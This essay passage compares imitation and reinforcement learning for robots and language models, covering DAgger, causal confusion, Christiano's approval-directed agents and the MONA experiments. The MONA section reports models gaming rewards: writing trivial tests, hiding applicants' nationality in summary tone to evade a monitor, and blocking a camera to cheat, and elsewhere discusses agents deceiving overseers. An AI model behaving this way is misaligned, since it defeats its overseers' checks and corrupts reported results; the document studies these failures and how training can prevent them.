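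Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. Silver and Sutton also warn that an agent trained to copy human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and could have found a better explanation only by testing ideas against the world.

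They similarly object to training an agent on opinions of an action that people form before seeing its results, because the agent can't discover a better strategy if its raters fail to appreciate it. They would prefer to reward a recipe assistant based on whether someone enjoyed the cake rather than on an expert's view of the recipe. This objection applies to approval-directed agents as well as imitators.

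Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaProof had a reliable score and plenty of practice, so its success is weak evidence about first attempts in a new domain. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that the reinforcement learners that mastered games didn't progress from closed problems with precise rewards to the open-ended real world. Models trained on human data became competent at a much wider range of tasks, so the history they describe favours imitation on breadth.

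Their definition of reinforcement learning is also unusually wide, covering any adaptation by trial and error, whether the agent changes its weights or responds to feedback in its context window. A frozen imitator that tries one way of stopping a leak, sees it fail and tries another would count as learning by reinforcement. Byrnes would not call this real continual learning, so the two positions overlap less than they first appear to. Silver and Sutton also warn that agents which pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances to intervene.

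### New mathematics from language models

In the March 2026 discussion, Byrnes said that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frames. Later results make this claim harder to maintain. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described progress by an unreleased version of its model Claude on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide.

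More results followed in the autumn. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, including quantum complexity and lattice cryptography. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, in October and that human experts have since worked through the proof.

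On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the checks the Lean community used to certify it the next day.

These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read, but Byrnes's claim was about new concepts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which suggests that it recombines a great deal of existing work. The Lean check establishes that the proof is correct, but not which of its ideas are new. Maynard's comment about the August result is more direct evidence against Byrnes's claim.

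Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so later parts probably relied on many intermediate results that were not in any training text. If Claude's weights stayed fixed, its context and notes must have held a large body of new, interdependent mathematics, which we would not expect from Byrnes's account. If Anthropic retrained the model along the way, an outer training loop was partly responsible for the proof. Even if the weights stayed fixed, the results could be new while using only familiar concepts.

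Alpöge also contributed a good deal over months of work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Torres notes that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, so its models had less guidance on those.

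None of this evidence separates the effects of imitation from those of reinforcement learning, since developers usually train language models with both. Reinforcement learning may have taught a model to search for proofs, but the number theory it used in the search came largely from human writing.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to check. Byrnes said that an earlier AI system relied on the proof checker Lean to check its proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such software existed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to extend to "anything you can definitely test". That would cover many new domains, but in the warehouse a badly stored drum may go unnoticed until it leaks.

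## What changes when the learner can practise or ask in the new domain

If an engineer scores the robot's deliveries in a new warehouse for a month and a program keeps training the robot on those scores, it will probably do better there than a robot with the same past but no engineer. An imitator can also get feedback, by asking its expert what to do, so there are four cases to compare: reinforcement learning and imitation, each with and without feedback in the new domain.

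| | No feedback in the new domain | Feedback in the new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator | It acts on what it learned from recordings | An expert tells it what to do in the situations it reaches |
| Reinforcement learner | It acts on what it learned from earlier rewards | It tries actions there and receives a score for them |

Christiano's claim of rough equality applies to learners without feedback, and it depends on a competent expert and an ability to plan. Many arguments for reinforcement learning rely on comparing a learner that has feedback with an imitator that has none. Byrnes contrasts a deep Q-network that keeps learning with an imitator whose weights are frozen. Silver and Sutton contrast agents that learn from consequences with models that copied human text. These comparisons show that feedback is valuable, but not that a learner gains more from a score than it would from an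 expert's answers.

A similar mismatch can arise before the robot reaches the new domain. A cloned policy never acts during training, whereas a reinforcement learner does and gets scores for its own mistakes. The reinforcement learner may therefore have practised recovering from errors that the cloned policy never encountered in training.

### How small errors accumulate

A cloned policy can make mistakes that put the robot in situations missing from the log, even in a familiar warehouse. If the robot cuts a corner and stops at an angle, half a metre from a shelf, it has no recording of how to get out, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong too.

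Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can cost. Let $T$ be the number of steps in a shift, and let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's mistake rate per step in the situations the driver gets into. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{extra cost compared with the driver}\ \le\ \varepsilon T^2$$

The bound has one factor of $T$ because the robot can slip at any of $T$ steps, and another because a single slip can spoil up to $T$ steps. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 100 wrong steps. The shift has only 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

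The true cost is lower, but it does grow steeply. If the robot has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and never recovers, the expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

The same sum gives 0.53 bad steps for a shift of 10 steps, so a shift ten times as long has about 70 times as many.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. An engineer trains a policy on the driver's log and then lets the robot drive. For each situation the robot reached, the driver records what she would have done, such as reversing away from the shelf. The engineer adds the driver's answers to the log, trains a new policy on the whole log, and repeats the process. The engineer finally keeps the policy that does best in validation.

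For a policy with a mistake rate of $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the bound becomes

$$\text{extra cost compared with the driver}\ \le\ u\,\varepsilon T$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a wrong turn wastes one step, $u$ is 1 and the bound for our shift falls from 100 to 1. If it takes five steps to get back on course, the bound is 5. But if one wrong action ruins the rest of the shift, $u$ is about 100 and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

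The two bounds also use different mistake rates. The learner gets into messier situations than the driver does, so a policy with a mistake rate of 0.01 on her log may have a higher rate on its own route.

### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade, researchers took the factor of $T^2$ as a basic weakness of cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often disappears. They studied cloning with the logarithmic objective, the one in common use, and an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. With a probability of at least $1-\delta$,

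$$\text{lost reward}\ \le\ \frac{8R\,\ln\!\left(2|\Pi|/\delta\right)}{n}$$

where $R$ is the most reward available in a whole shift, $n$ is the number of recorded shifts, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses between. The length of the shift doesn't appear. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 recorded shifts guarantee that the robot loses no more than 10% of $R$, whether a shift has 50 steps or 5,000. (A neural network can express far more than a million policies, so the figure is only an illustration.)

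The proof counts whole shifts rather than steps. The robot and the driver face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in a shift is the same whichever of them is driving. That chance depends on how many complete shifts the log contains. The robot loses at most $R$ on a shift with a disagreement.

This is compatible with the older bound, because $\varepsilon$ falls as the recorded shifts get longer. Suppose the robot and the driver disagree once in every ten shifts. If a shift has 100 steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10. If it has 1,000 steps, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001 and $\varepsilon T^2$ is 100. In both cases the bound is a tenth of the number of steps in a shift.

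The result requires that the learner's network can represent the expert's policy and that it uses the same weights at every step, as nearly all modern systems do. The total reward must also stay within a fixed range. If every step can earn a full point, $R$ equals $T$ and the loss can grow in proportion to $T$, though still not to $T^2$. Foster and his co-authors proved that without further assumptions, no method of asking the expert can improve on this across all problems. An expert who varies her actions is harder to copy, and asking her doesn't generally remove that difficulty.

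Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. They cloned experts in a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, using the same network design for expert and imitator, and varied the task length from 50 to 500 steps. The gap between imitator and expert didn't grow with length, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. It did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complicated policy.

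Asking can still help in some cases. Foster and colleagues give an example where the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. An imitator that can ask skips the pattern and learns the correction. In another example, the expert never visits the one situation that would reveal which of two policies she follows. The robot in the corridor has the same problem, because only a parcel outside cell 7 would reveal the driver's goal. DAgger wouldn't find that situation either, so the learner has to seek it out.

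The expert may also be too complex for the learner's network to represent. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, found that asking the expert didn't help language models that could represent it, and proved that asking can help models that can't, even in a single-step task.

The comparison also depends on how one counts the expert's work. Foster and colleagues count whole recorded shifts, while Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual answers. They proved that asking has the better guarantee if one answer takes much less than $R/u$ times as much work as one recorded step, which is 20 times as much when $R = 100$ and $u = 5$. In simulations with 1,000 steps, their method matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled situations.

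All these guarantees assume that the robot works where the driver made her recordings. In a new domain, nothing in the log limits $\varepsilon$, and a robot that gets half its choices among leaking drums wrong will do badly however short the task is. Foster and colleagues' result therefore removes a reason to think that copying is fragile in the domain where the recordings were made, but it doesn't guarantee that copying will work in a new one.

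### Copying the brake light

More recordings may not help if an imitator has learned the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a policy that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and the cause is a pedestrian in the road.

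This rule can be very accurate on a log. Suppose the log has 1,000 steps, including 10 stops of 10 steps each, and the light shows whether the driver braked in the previous step. "Brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each stop and the first step after it, which gives 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. But a robot that follows the rule and starts with the light off will never brake, because the light comes on only after braking.

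De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier simulated driving experiment, which compared a policy that could see the car's recent path with one that could not. The policy that saw the path predicted held-out driving better. But when it drove the simulated car, it went little more than half as far as the other policy and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4.

Interaction exposes the error because the robot encounters situations where it should brake even though the light is off, such as when it approaches a pallet. If it can ask the driver, she answers "brake", and the log now has an entry that contradicts the rule of braking only when the light is on. If the robot is a reinforcement learner, the penalty for hitting the pallet has the same effect.

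De Haan and colleagues trained a network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so that $n$ inputs gave $2^n$ candidate policies. To choose among them, they either asked an expert about situations where the policies chose different actions, or let the policies act and recorded one total score per run. On two simple control tasks, the scores were enough to identify the right inputs after tens of runs. Asking the expert also helped on these tasks, with far fewer queries than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one and tens of thousands on the other. In Atari games, the scores worked but asking the expert did not. A small amount of reward can therefore correct a policy otherwise learned from demonstrations.

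Designers can sometimes avoid the problem without interaction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) corrects imitators that repeat their previous action, but designers must know in advance which cue misleads them. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each known form of the problem has so far needed its own fix, and the general remedy, asking the expert, takes a lot of resources.

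Reinforcement learning can also go wrong when people's judgements define the reward. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which reward functions learned from human preferences picked up misleading cues even with large numbers of comparisons, so practice would make the robot better at pursuing the wrong thing.

### What practice does for robots

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a simulated robot arm. They started with OpenVLA, an open network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements. The arm had to pick up an object and put it in or on a receptacle, and training used 16 objects and 16 table surfaces.

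The imitator learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program. Liu and colleagues had tried up to 64,000, but performance stopped improving at about 16,000. The reinforcement learner began with a version of OpenVLA trained on 140 demonstrations, then practised in the training scenes. It earned a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. Neither learner received any feedback in the test scenes.

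The last two columns below divide each success rate by the same learner's rate in training conditions.

| Test | Imitator's success | Reinforcement learner's success | Share kept by imitator | Share kept by reinforcement learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Unseen tables | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Unseen objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| Unfamiliar starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
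| Object moved during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

The reinforcement learner had the higher success rate throughout, but on unseen tables this was only because it started from a higher level, and both learners lost about the same share. It generalised better to unfamiliar objects and, above all, to positions that the demonstrations didn't cover. When someone moved the object halfway through an attempt, the imitator kept reaching for the wrong place, probably because the planner's demonstrations contained no such cases. The reinforcement learner had missed many grasps in practice and had learned to try again.

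We would expect this pattern from accumulating errors, but it leaves open how much of the benefit came from the reward, because only the reinforcement learner had experience of its own mistakes. A fairer comparison would use an imitator trained with DAgger in the same scenes, with the motion planner supplying the actions to imitate, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one. Some work on language models suggests that the experience matters most. *Towards On-Policy SFT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) both attribute most of reinforcement learning's benefit to training on the model's own output.

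The basic result seems reliable, at least in this simulator. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeated the training, and its reinforcement learners scored within a point or two of the original ones. It also reports an average success rate in unfamiliar conditions of about 75% for reinforcement and 55% for imitation.

Other robot studies found that practice in one setting hardly helped in others. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) describes a robot model that was trained by imitation and then practised by reinforcement in a single simulator. On tests outside that simulator, its success rate rose by less than one percentage point or fell slightly. With moving objects, which it had never practised on, its success rate went from 25.7% to 26.6%. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a standard model received rewards for success on its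 training instructions and scenes. Its success rate on swapped scenes and new tasks changed by at most 4 percentage points.

These findings are consistent with those of Liu and colleagues if practice mainly teaches a robot to recover from physical errors. That skill helps when an object is in an odd place, but it doesn't help the robot understand an unfamiliar instruction. The starting points also differed, and a model with extensive imitation training has less to gain from practice than one trained on 140 demonstrations.

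Imitators improve quickly when they get feedback in a new setting. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot learned to fold a box and hang up a jacket from recordings of people, whose bodies work differently from its own. On average it completed 6.8% of the task at first, 50.7% after one round of DAgger, and 79.8% after a second. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reports that occasional human steering let a robot complete tasks in a new layout. Training on the steered attempts then raised its success rate, while the amount of steering it needed fell or stayed about the same. Any claim that reinforcement learning adapts better has to be tested against imitators that also get feedback.

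### What feedback costs

Giving an imitator feedback takes an expert's time. In its original form, DAgger needs the expert's answer for every situation the learner reaches. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, a 2025 survey, notes that the expert was therefore usually another algorithm. *IndustryNav* (2025), a test of navigation in simulated warehouses, uses a route-planning program as the expert. Such a program can keep answering indefinitely, but it needs a map of the place, and the imitator may still fail in layouts unlike those it trained on.

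Engineers usually save time by having a human expert watch the robot and take over only when something goes wrong. The system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) keeps the last five seconds of the robot's movements, so an operator can choose a point just before the trouble began and correct the robot from there. The system runs 30,000 training updates after each round of corrections. The person also has to choose which failures to work on. In *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinner in a clothes-folding contest for robots describes concentrating on the hardest starting positions and then finding that the final round mostly used easier ones.

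A reinforcement learner doesn't need a person to show it the right action, but it needs many attempts and a score that is correct in the new domain. The contestant had no reward function for the real robot, so a person had to watch it. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the reinforcement learner took about 400,000 simulated steps to overtake the imitator on unseen objects and tables. At five steps a second, a real arm would need about 22 hours of uninterrupted movement, plus time to put the objects back after each attempt, and some attempts would break things.

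### Mistakes that cannot be undone

If the robot has a 20% chance of driving into the first chemical spill it meets, neither a penalty afterwards nor a correction from the driver once it is in the spill changes that chance. Either can make the robot safer at the second spill, but it may never reach a second if the first starts a fire. In that case, $u$ is as large as the whole task and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

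A learner can practise harmlessly in a simulator, provided the simulator's designers already know how the chemical behaves. Recorded human driving is a poor substitute because, as de Haan and colleagues point out, one can't put a driver into every dangerous situation a learner might get into.

An expert's advice can come before the robot acts, whereas reward can only come afterwards. A robot that stops at the edge of the spill and asks may therefore avoid the accident altogether. But ordinary DAgger lets the learner act and collects the expert's answers later. To ask in time, the robot must recognise from its earlier training that it has reached a situation it doesn't understand. Alternatively, an operator can watch the robot and take over, if she sees the danger early enough.

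## When the imitator cannot match the expert, and approval as a substitute

A machine can use an expert's answer only if it can carry that answer out. A robot may predict exactly what its driver would do about a leaking drum and still lack the speed, dexterity or judgement to do it. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano concluded that this problem makes copying a seriously flawed approach to safe AI, though he thought it more sensible than it first appears.

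### A robot that can copy only the failures

Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person builds the stack in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to build the stack, but it can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person most closely by failing every time, even though anyone would want it to build the stack slowly instead.

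The simplest measure is the chance that the robot and the person do the same thing if each makes one attempt. A robot that always fails matches the person whenever the person fails, which is 5% of the time. A robot that always stacks slowly never matches the person, because the person never takes 10 seconds.

Another common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the person shows behaviour $x$, and $Q(x)$ the probability that the robot does. Then

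$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The order matters because $D(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ averages over what the person does, while $D(Q\,\Vert\,P)$ averages over what the robot does. Either is infinite if the first distribution includes a behaviour that has zero probability under the second.

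| What the robot does | Chance of matching the person | $D(Q\,\Vert\,P)$ | $D(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | infinite |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, fails 5% | 0.25% | infinite | infinite |
| Always fails | 5% | ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 | infinite |

Christiano's result comes from $D(Q\,\Vert\,P)$. This divergence is infinite if even one trial in a thousand is a slow success, so a robot that minimises it must always fail. Behaviour cloning minimises the other direction, $D(P\,\Vert\,Q)$, which is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never produces the 3-second stack. $D(P\,\Vert\,Q)$ therefore can't be used to rank the robot's options.

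The infinities come from treating some behaviours as strictly impossible, but removing them doesn't help the robot much. Suppose it manages the quick method once in 1,000 trials. As measured by $D(P\,\Vert\,Q)$, the robot is still closer to the person if it fails in all 999 of the other trials (6.36) than if it fails 5% of the time and otherwise stacks slowly (6.51).

Christiano also says that the robot is hardest to tell apart from the person when it always fails. That is true, but a robot that fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise is just as hard to tell apart. If a judge sees one trial, which is equally likely to be the person's or the robot's, the best possible judge is right 97.5% of the time with either robot. A robot can therefore do as well as possible on this test without always failing.

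A designer could avoid the problem by recording less. If the designer logs only whether the stack was standing at the end, a slow success counts the same as a quick one, and a robot that always succeeds matches the person 95% of the time. But this means deciding that speed doesn't matter, which is true for stacking toy blocks but not for catching a falling box. Somebody would have to make a similar decision for every feature of every task, and Christiano doubted that the problem has an easy, principled solution.

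### What happens to the promise of a safe copy

For Christiano, the main attraction of a copy was that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user wouldn't hatch an elaborate plot to take over the world, neither would the copy. This guarantee is unusually simple to understand, but it applies only to an exact copy. What an inexact copy does depends on how its training scores near misses. The user may not even want the guarantee, since it would rule out slow stacking, which the person never does.

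A close but imperfect imitation can be dangerous. Suppose the driver avoids people who step into the aisle by swerving sharply, and a robot with a heavier load can't turn as fast. The closest movement it can make may be a wider swerve that passes through the spot where the person is standing. Braking would be safer, but she never brakes in these situations, so it looks like a poor imitation. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitators are probably safe assumes an imitator that predicts people well, so we can conclude little from it about a machine that predicts people well but can't physically do what they do.

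Part of the mismatch disappears if the expert works through the machine's body. Christiano suggests thinking of the user as operating the machine by remote control, so that the user's commands have the same format as the machine's. The user may know things that the machine's sensors don't detect, but the imitator can still predict the user's commands from the readings it has. The warehouse log already works this way. Remote control removes the difference in bodies but not the difference in skill, because the driver may judge a gap from a blurred image in a way that the robot's network can't reproduce. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for cloning also holds only if the network can represent the expert's policy.

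New domains could make the mismatch worse. On Arbital, Christiano observes that researchers who train imitators tend to choose tasks that their systems can do, by methods that the systems can copy. This hides the problem in familiar settings. Nobody chose the leaking drum to suit the robot's abilities, or asked the driver to handle it in a way the robot can manage. A reinforcement learner has an advantage because its training rewards what it achieves with its own abilities, so if the reward is for a standing stack, the slow method gets full credit.

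### Demonstrations that the machine can follow

Christiano gives an example that builds on Abbeel and Ng's method, in which an evaluator called Eva looks for a way of scoring behaviour that rates the expert above the learner. Suppose a human playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. Eva may settle on the rule that only humans collect stars. A learner that keeps trying for stars may then earn very few points, even if it could otherwise do as well as the human. One repair is to change what the expert does.

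Christiano proposes that the person look at Eva's rule and stop collecting stars. The person then plays for the highest score possible without doing anything that gives them away as human, Eva looks for a new rule, and they repeat the process. For the blocks, the teacher would slow down to 10 seconds. This approach takes more of the expert's time, and it may be hard for a person to play as a machine would. Christiano suggests giving the person an AI assistant that carries out instructions such as "move to this point", so that the movements look like a machine's.

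The same kind of help could address the opposite mismatch, where the machine can do more than the person. Many robots already do things that someone steering them by hand would find very difficult. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano therefore suggests that the machine imitate a person who has help from AI. One system might perform basic motions while a person chooses their sequence, and a second system would learn to choose the sequence from recordings of this joint work. The second system could then help the person produce the next demonstrations.

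An AI that imitates an assisted person could exceed unaided human ability. Christiano suspected that this approach could make full use of AI's capabilities, but he called this a big open question. The assistance also weakens the safety guarantee, because the person may approve of movements or calculations that they can't follow in detail. The approach also requires demonstrations of the assisted person at work. A new domain doesn't supply these, so the imitator still has to work out what a person with those tools would do there.

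### How an approval-directed agent chooses

Christiano's other fix is to go back to maximising something. Designers could infer the goal behind the demonstrations and have the machine pursue it, or have a person score each action for how well it reproduces the intended behaviour. A person scoring the block-stacking robot would give the slow success a high mark and the collapse a low one, without anyone having to specify how similar a slow stack is to a fast one.

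An approval-directed agent applies this idea to every decision. Christiano calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. If $\rho(a)$ is the rating that Hugh would give to action $a$ after considering it at length, and $K$ is everything Arthur knows, then Arthur takes the action

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\rho(a)\mid K\right]$$

Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest estimate. Hugh doesn't have to be present. Christiano imagines asking a system that understands ordinary language how good Hugh would say an action was, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. A program would repeat the question for each action.

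Because the rating is imaginary, Hugh can take his time and use assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. On Arbital, Christiano prefers that Hugh reflect for a few hours rather than a very long time, since someone who reflected for long enough might come to care less about the real world or decide that they were living in a simulation.

Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying bags of absorbent clay when it comes across the leaking drum. Its driver would stop and call for help, so an imitator stops. The approval-directed robot also considers setting the bags in front of a floor drain to keep the fluid out of the sewer. It predicts a rating of 0.7 for stopping and 0.9 for blocking the drain, so it blocks the drain. The driver would never have thought of this, but she would see the point once she considered it.

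But she has to understand why the move is useful. If she doesn't know where the drain leads, she may rate the move at 0.4, and the robot will stop even if it has worked out exactly where the fluid would go. Christiano says the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by whichever of Arthur and Hugh is less capable. A chess-playing agent of this kind would avoid moves that are strong for reasons Hugh can't understand.

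How Hugh rates actions also matters. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can avoid this by rating actions according to what Arthur knew at the time, or by making the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. If he gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.999 for waiting, Arthur waits. Christiano also recommends that in high-stakes cases Hugh should rate asking the real Hugh highly, even if Arthur already knows the answer, because Arthur will then also ask when it wrongly thinks it knows.

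Judging an action takes less knowledge than judging a whole future. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* illustrates this with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. To guide the agent's choice, the overseer only needs to estimate which box is more likely to contain the diamond, using at least as much evidence and thought as the agent has. An overseer of a very knowledgeable machine therefore still needs to know a great deal. Developers who train an agent on real ratings must also carry out the careful reflection instead of imagining it, perhaps through week-long sessions between people and AI assistants. Christiano left open whether such sessions could inform people well enough.

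### The objection that this is still maximisation

An agent that takes the highest-rated action is maximising a score. Christiano hoped to avoid the dangers of goal-directed machines, so several readers asked what he had gained by replacing reward with approval. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects their comments and separates two worries. The agent might trick its overseer into giving high ratings, or the part that predicts ratings might develop goals of its own.

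The danger of trickery grows with the number of actions the agent considers. Suppose one possible action in a million is harmful but so misleading that the overseer would give it the top rating. An agent that compares 10 actions has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of coming across one. An agent that searches 10 million will almost certainly find one, and will take it if nothing else scores as high. A careful overseer makes such actions rarer, but a wide enough search will probably still find one.

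Christiano's main reply is that approval should also guide the agent's internal steps. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it, rather than because it helps find an action with a high rating. Hugh wouldn't approve of searching millions of actions for one that fools him, so Arthur wouldn't do it. In Christiano's terms, an action that gets reported approval without real approval doesn't get "approval for approved reasons". At the lowest level, the program just executes its next instruction, as a goal-directed program does.

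He also expected mistakes to be less harmful. If Hugh is apathetic and rates everything carelessly, Arthur behaves lazily and somebody notices, whereas a machine with a slightly wrong long-term goal has a reason to hide the error. Similarly, an agent that acts on approval shuts down if its user would approve of that, even if it thinks it could be more useful by staying on.

These replies narrow the objection but do not remove it. Ordinary training adjusts a network until its outputs earn high ratings, and the ratings do not show whether the network reached those outputs in an approved way. Christiano accepted that agents optimised for a human's reactions might produce actions that distort the human's judgement merely by being seen, and that some researchers considered this problem fatal to the whole approach. He thought the most important open question was whether anyone could realistically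 build an intelligent approval-directed agent without introducing goal-directed behaviour inside it. He guessed that the answer would depend on how AI developed.

Still, although both agents maximise something, only the goal-directed agent has a reason to take an action that looks pointless or bad today if it helps achieve its goal next month. With an approval-directed agent, the overseer judges each action at the time, so the agent could mislead the overseer with a plan of many steps only if every step looked good separately.

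### MONA: approval without looking at the results

In *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a training method close to Christiano's proposal, which they cite as a similar idea. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a machine takes two or more steps that together earn a high score in an unwanted way but wouldn't do so separately. For example, it might cover a camera and then do what the camera would have caught.

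Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so it can teach a machine to cover the camera. MONA removes that credit. In each situation $s$, it trains the policy to choose

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big[r_I(s,a)+r_A(s,a)\big]$$

Here $r_I$ is the immediate reward and $r_A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimisation is short-sighted (equivalent to a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0), so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The overseer must also rate the action without seeing its results.

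Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both in the main language-model experiments. In the first setting, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored whether the tests were correct, but not how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemini learned to write very easy tests. For a problem about removing repeated items from a list, it tested only the empty list, then wrote code that always returned an empty list. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training, but its code did better on high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

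In the second setting, the same kind of model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always matched the correct decision, whereas cash flow matched it in only 70% of applications. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning beat this limit without triggering the monitor. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances as sound for a Welsh teacher and worrying for an English one. The MONA model scored close to the limit, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect its results.

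The third setting was a small grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box in the hole, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box for another point. The agent lost 0.01 points per step and a game had at most 50 steps, so the second point always outweighed the penalty for extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while MONA agents pushed in only one box. When Farquhar and colleagues started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera, training eliminated the blocking.

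*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the published data for neural networks on this grid. The ordinary reinforcement learner blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of games and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA learner never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The contrast is less certain than these figures suggest, because Farquhar and colleagues had shown the best of three runs, and in one of the three the ordinary learner never discovered how to cheat.

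All three settings were designed so that cheating was rewarded and easy to observe, and the two with language models had only two steps. They provide good evidence that MONA removes an incentive to cheat, but they don't test new domains, since the agents faced the same kind of task throughout. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that just listed the expected answer to each test.

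### Where the approval comes from

The overseer in the grid experiment had perfect foresight, because the approval came from a computed solution to the intended task. Heath replaced it with simple classifiers that had learned to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. Heath points out that an agent that can hardly push a box has little chance to use one to cheat. The result therefore doesn't show whether learned approval is safe or merely too weak to teach anything.

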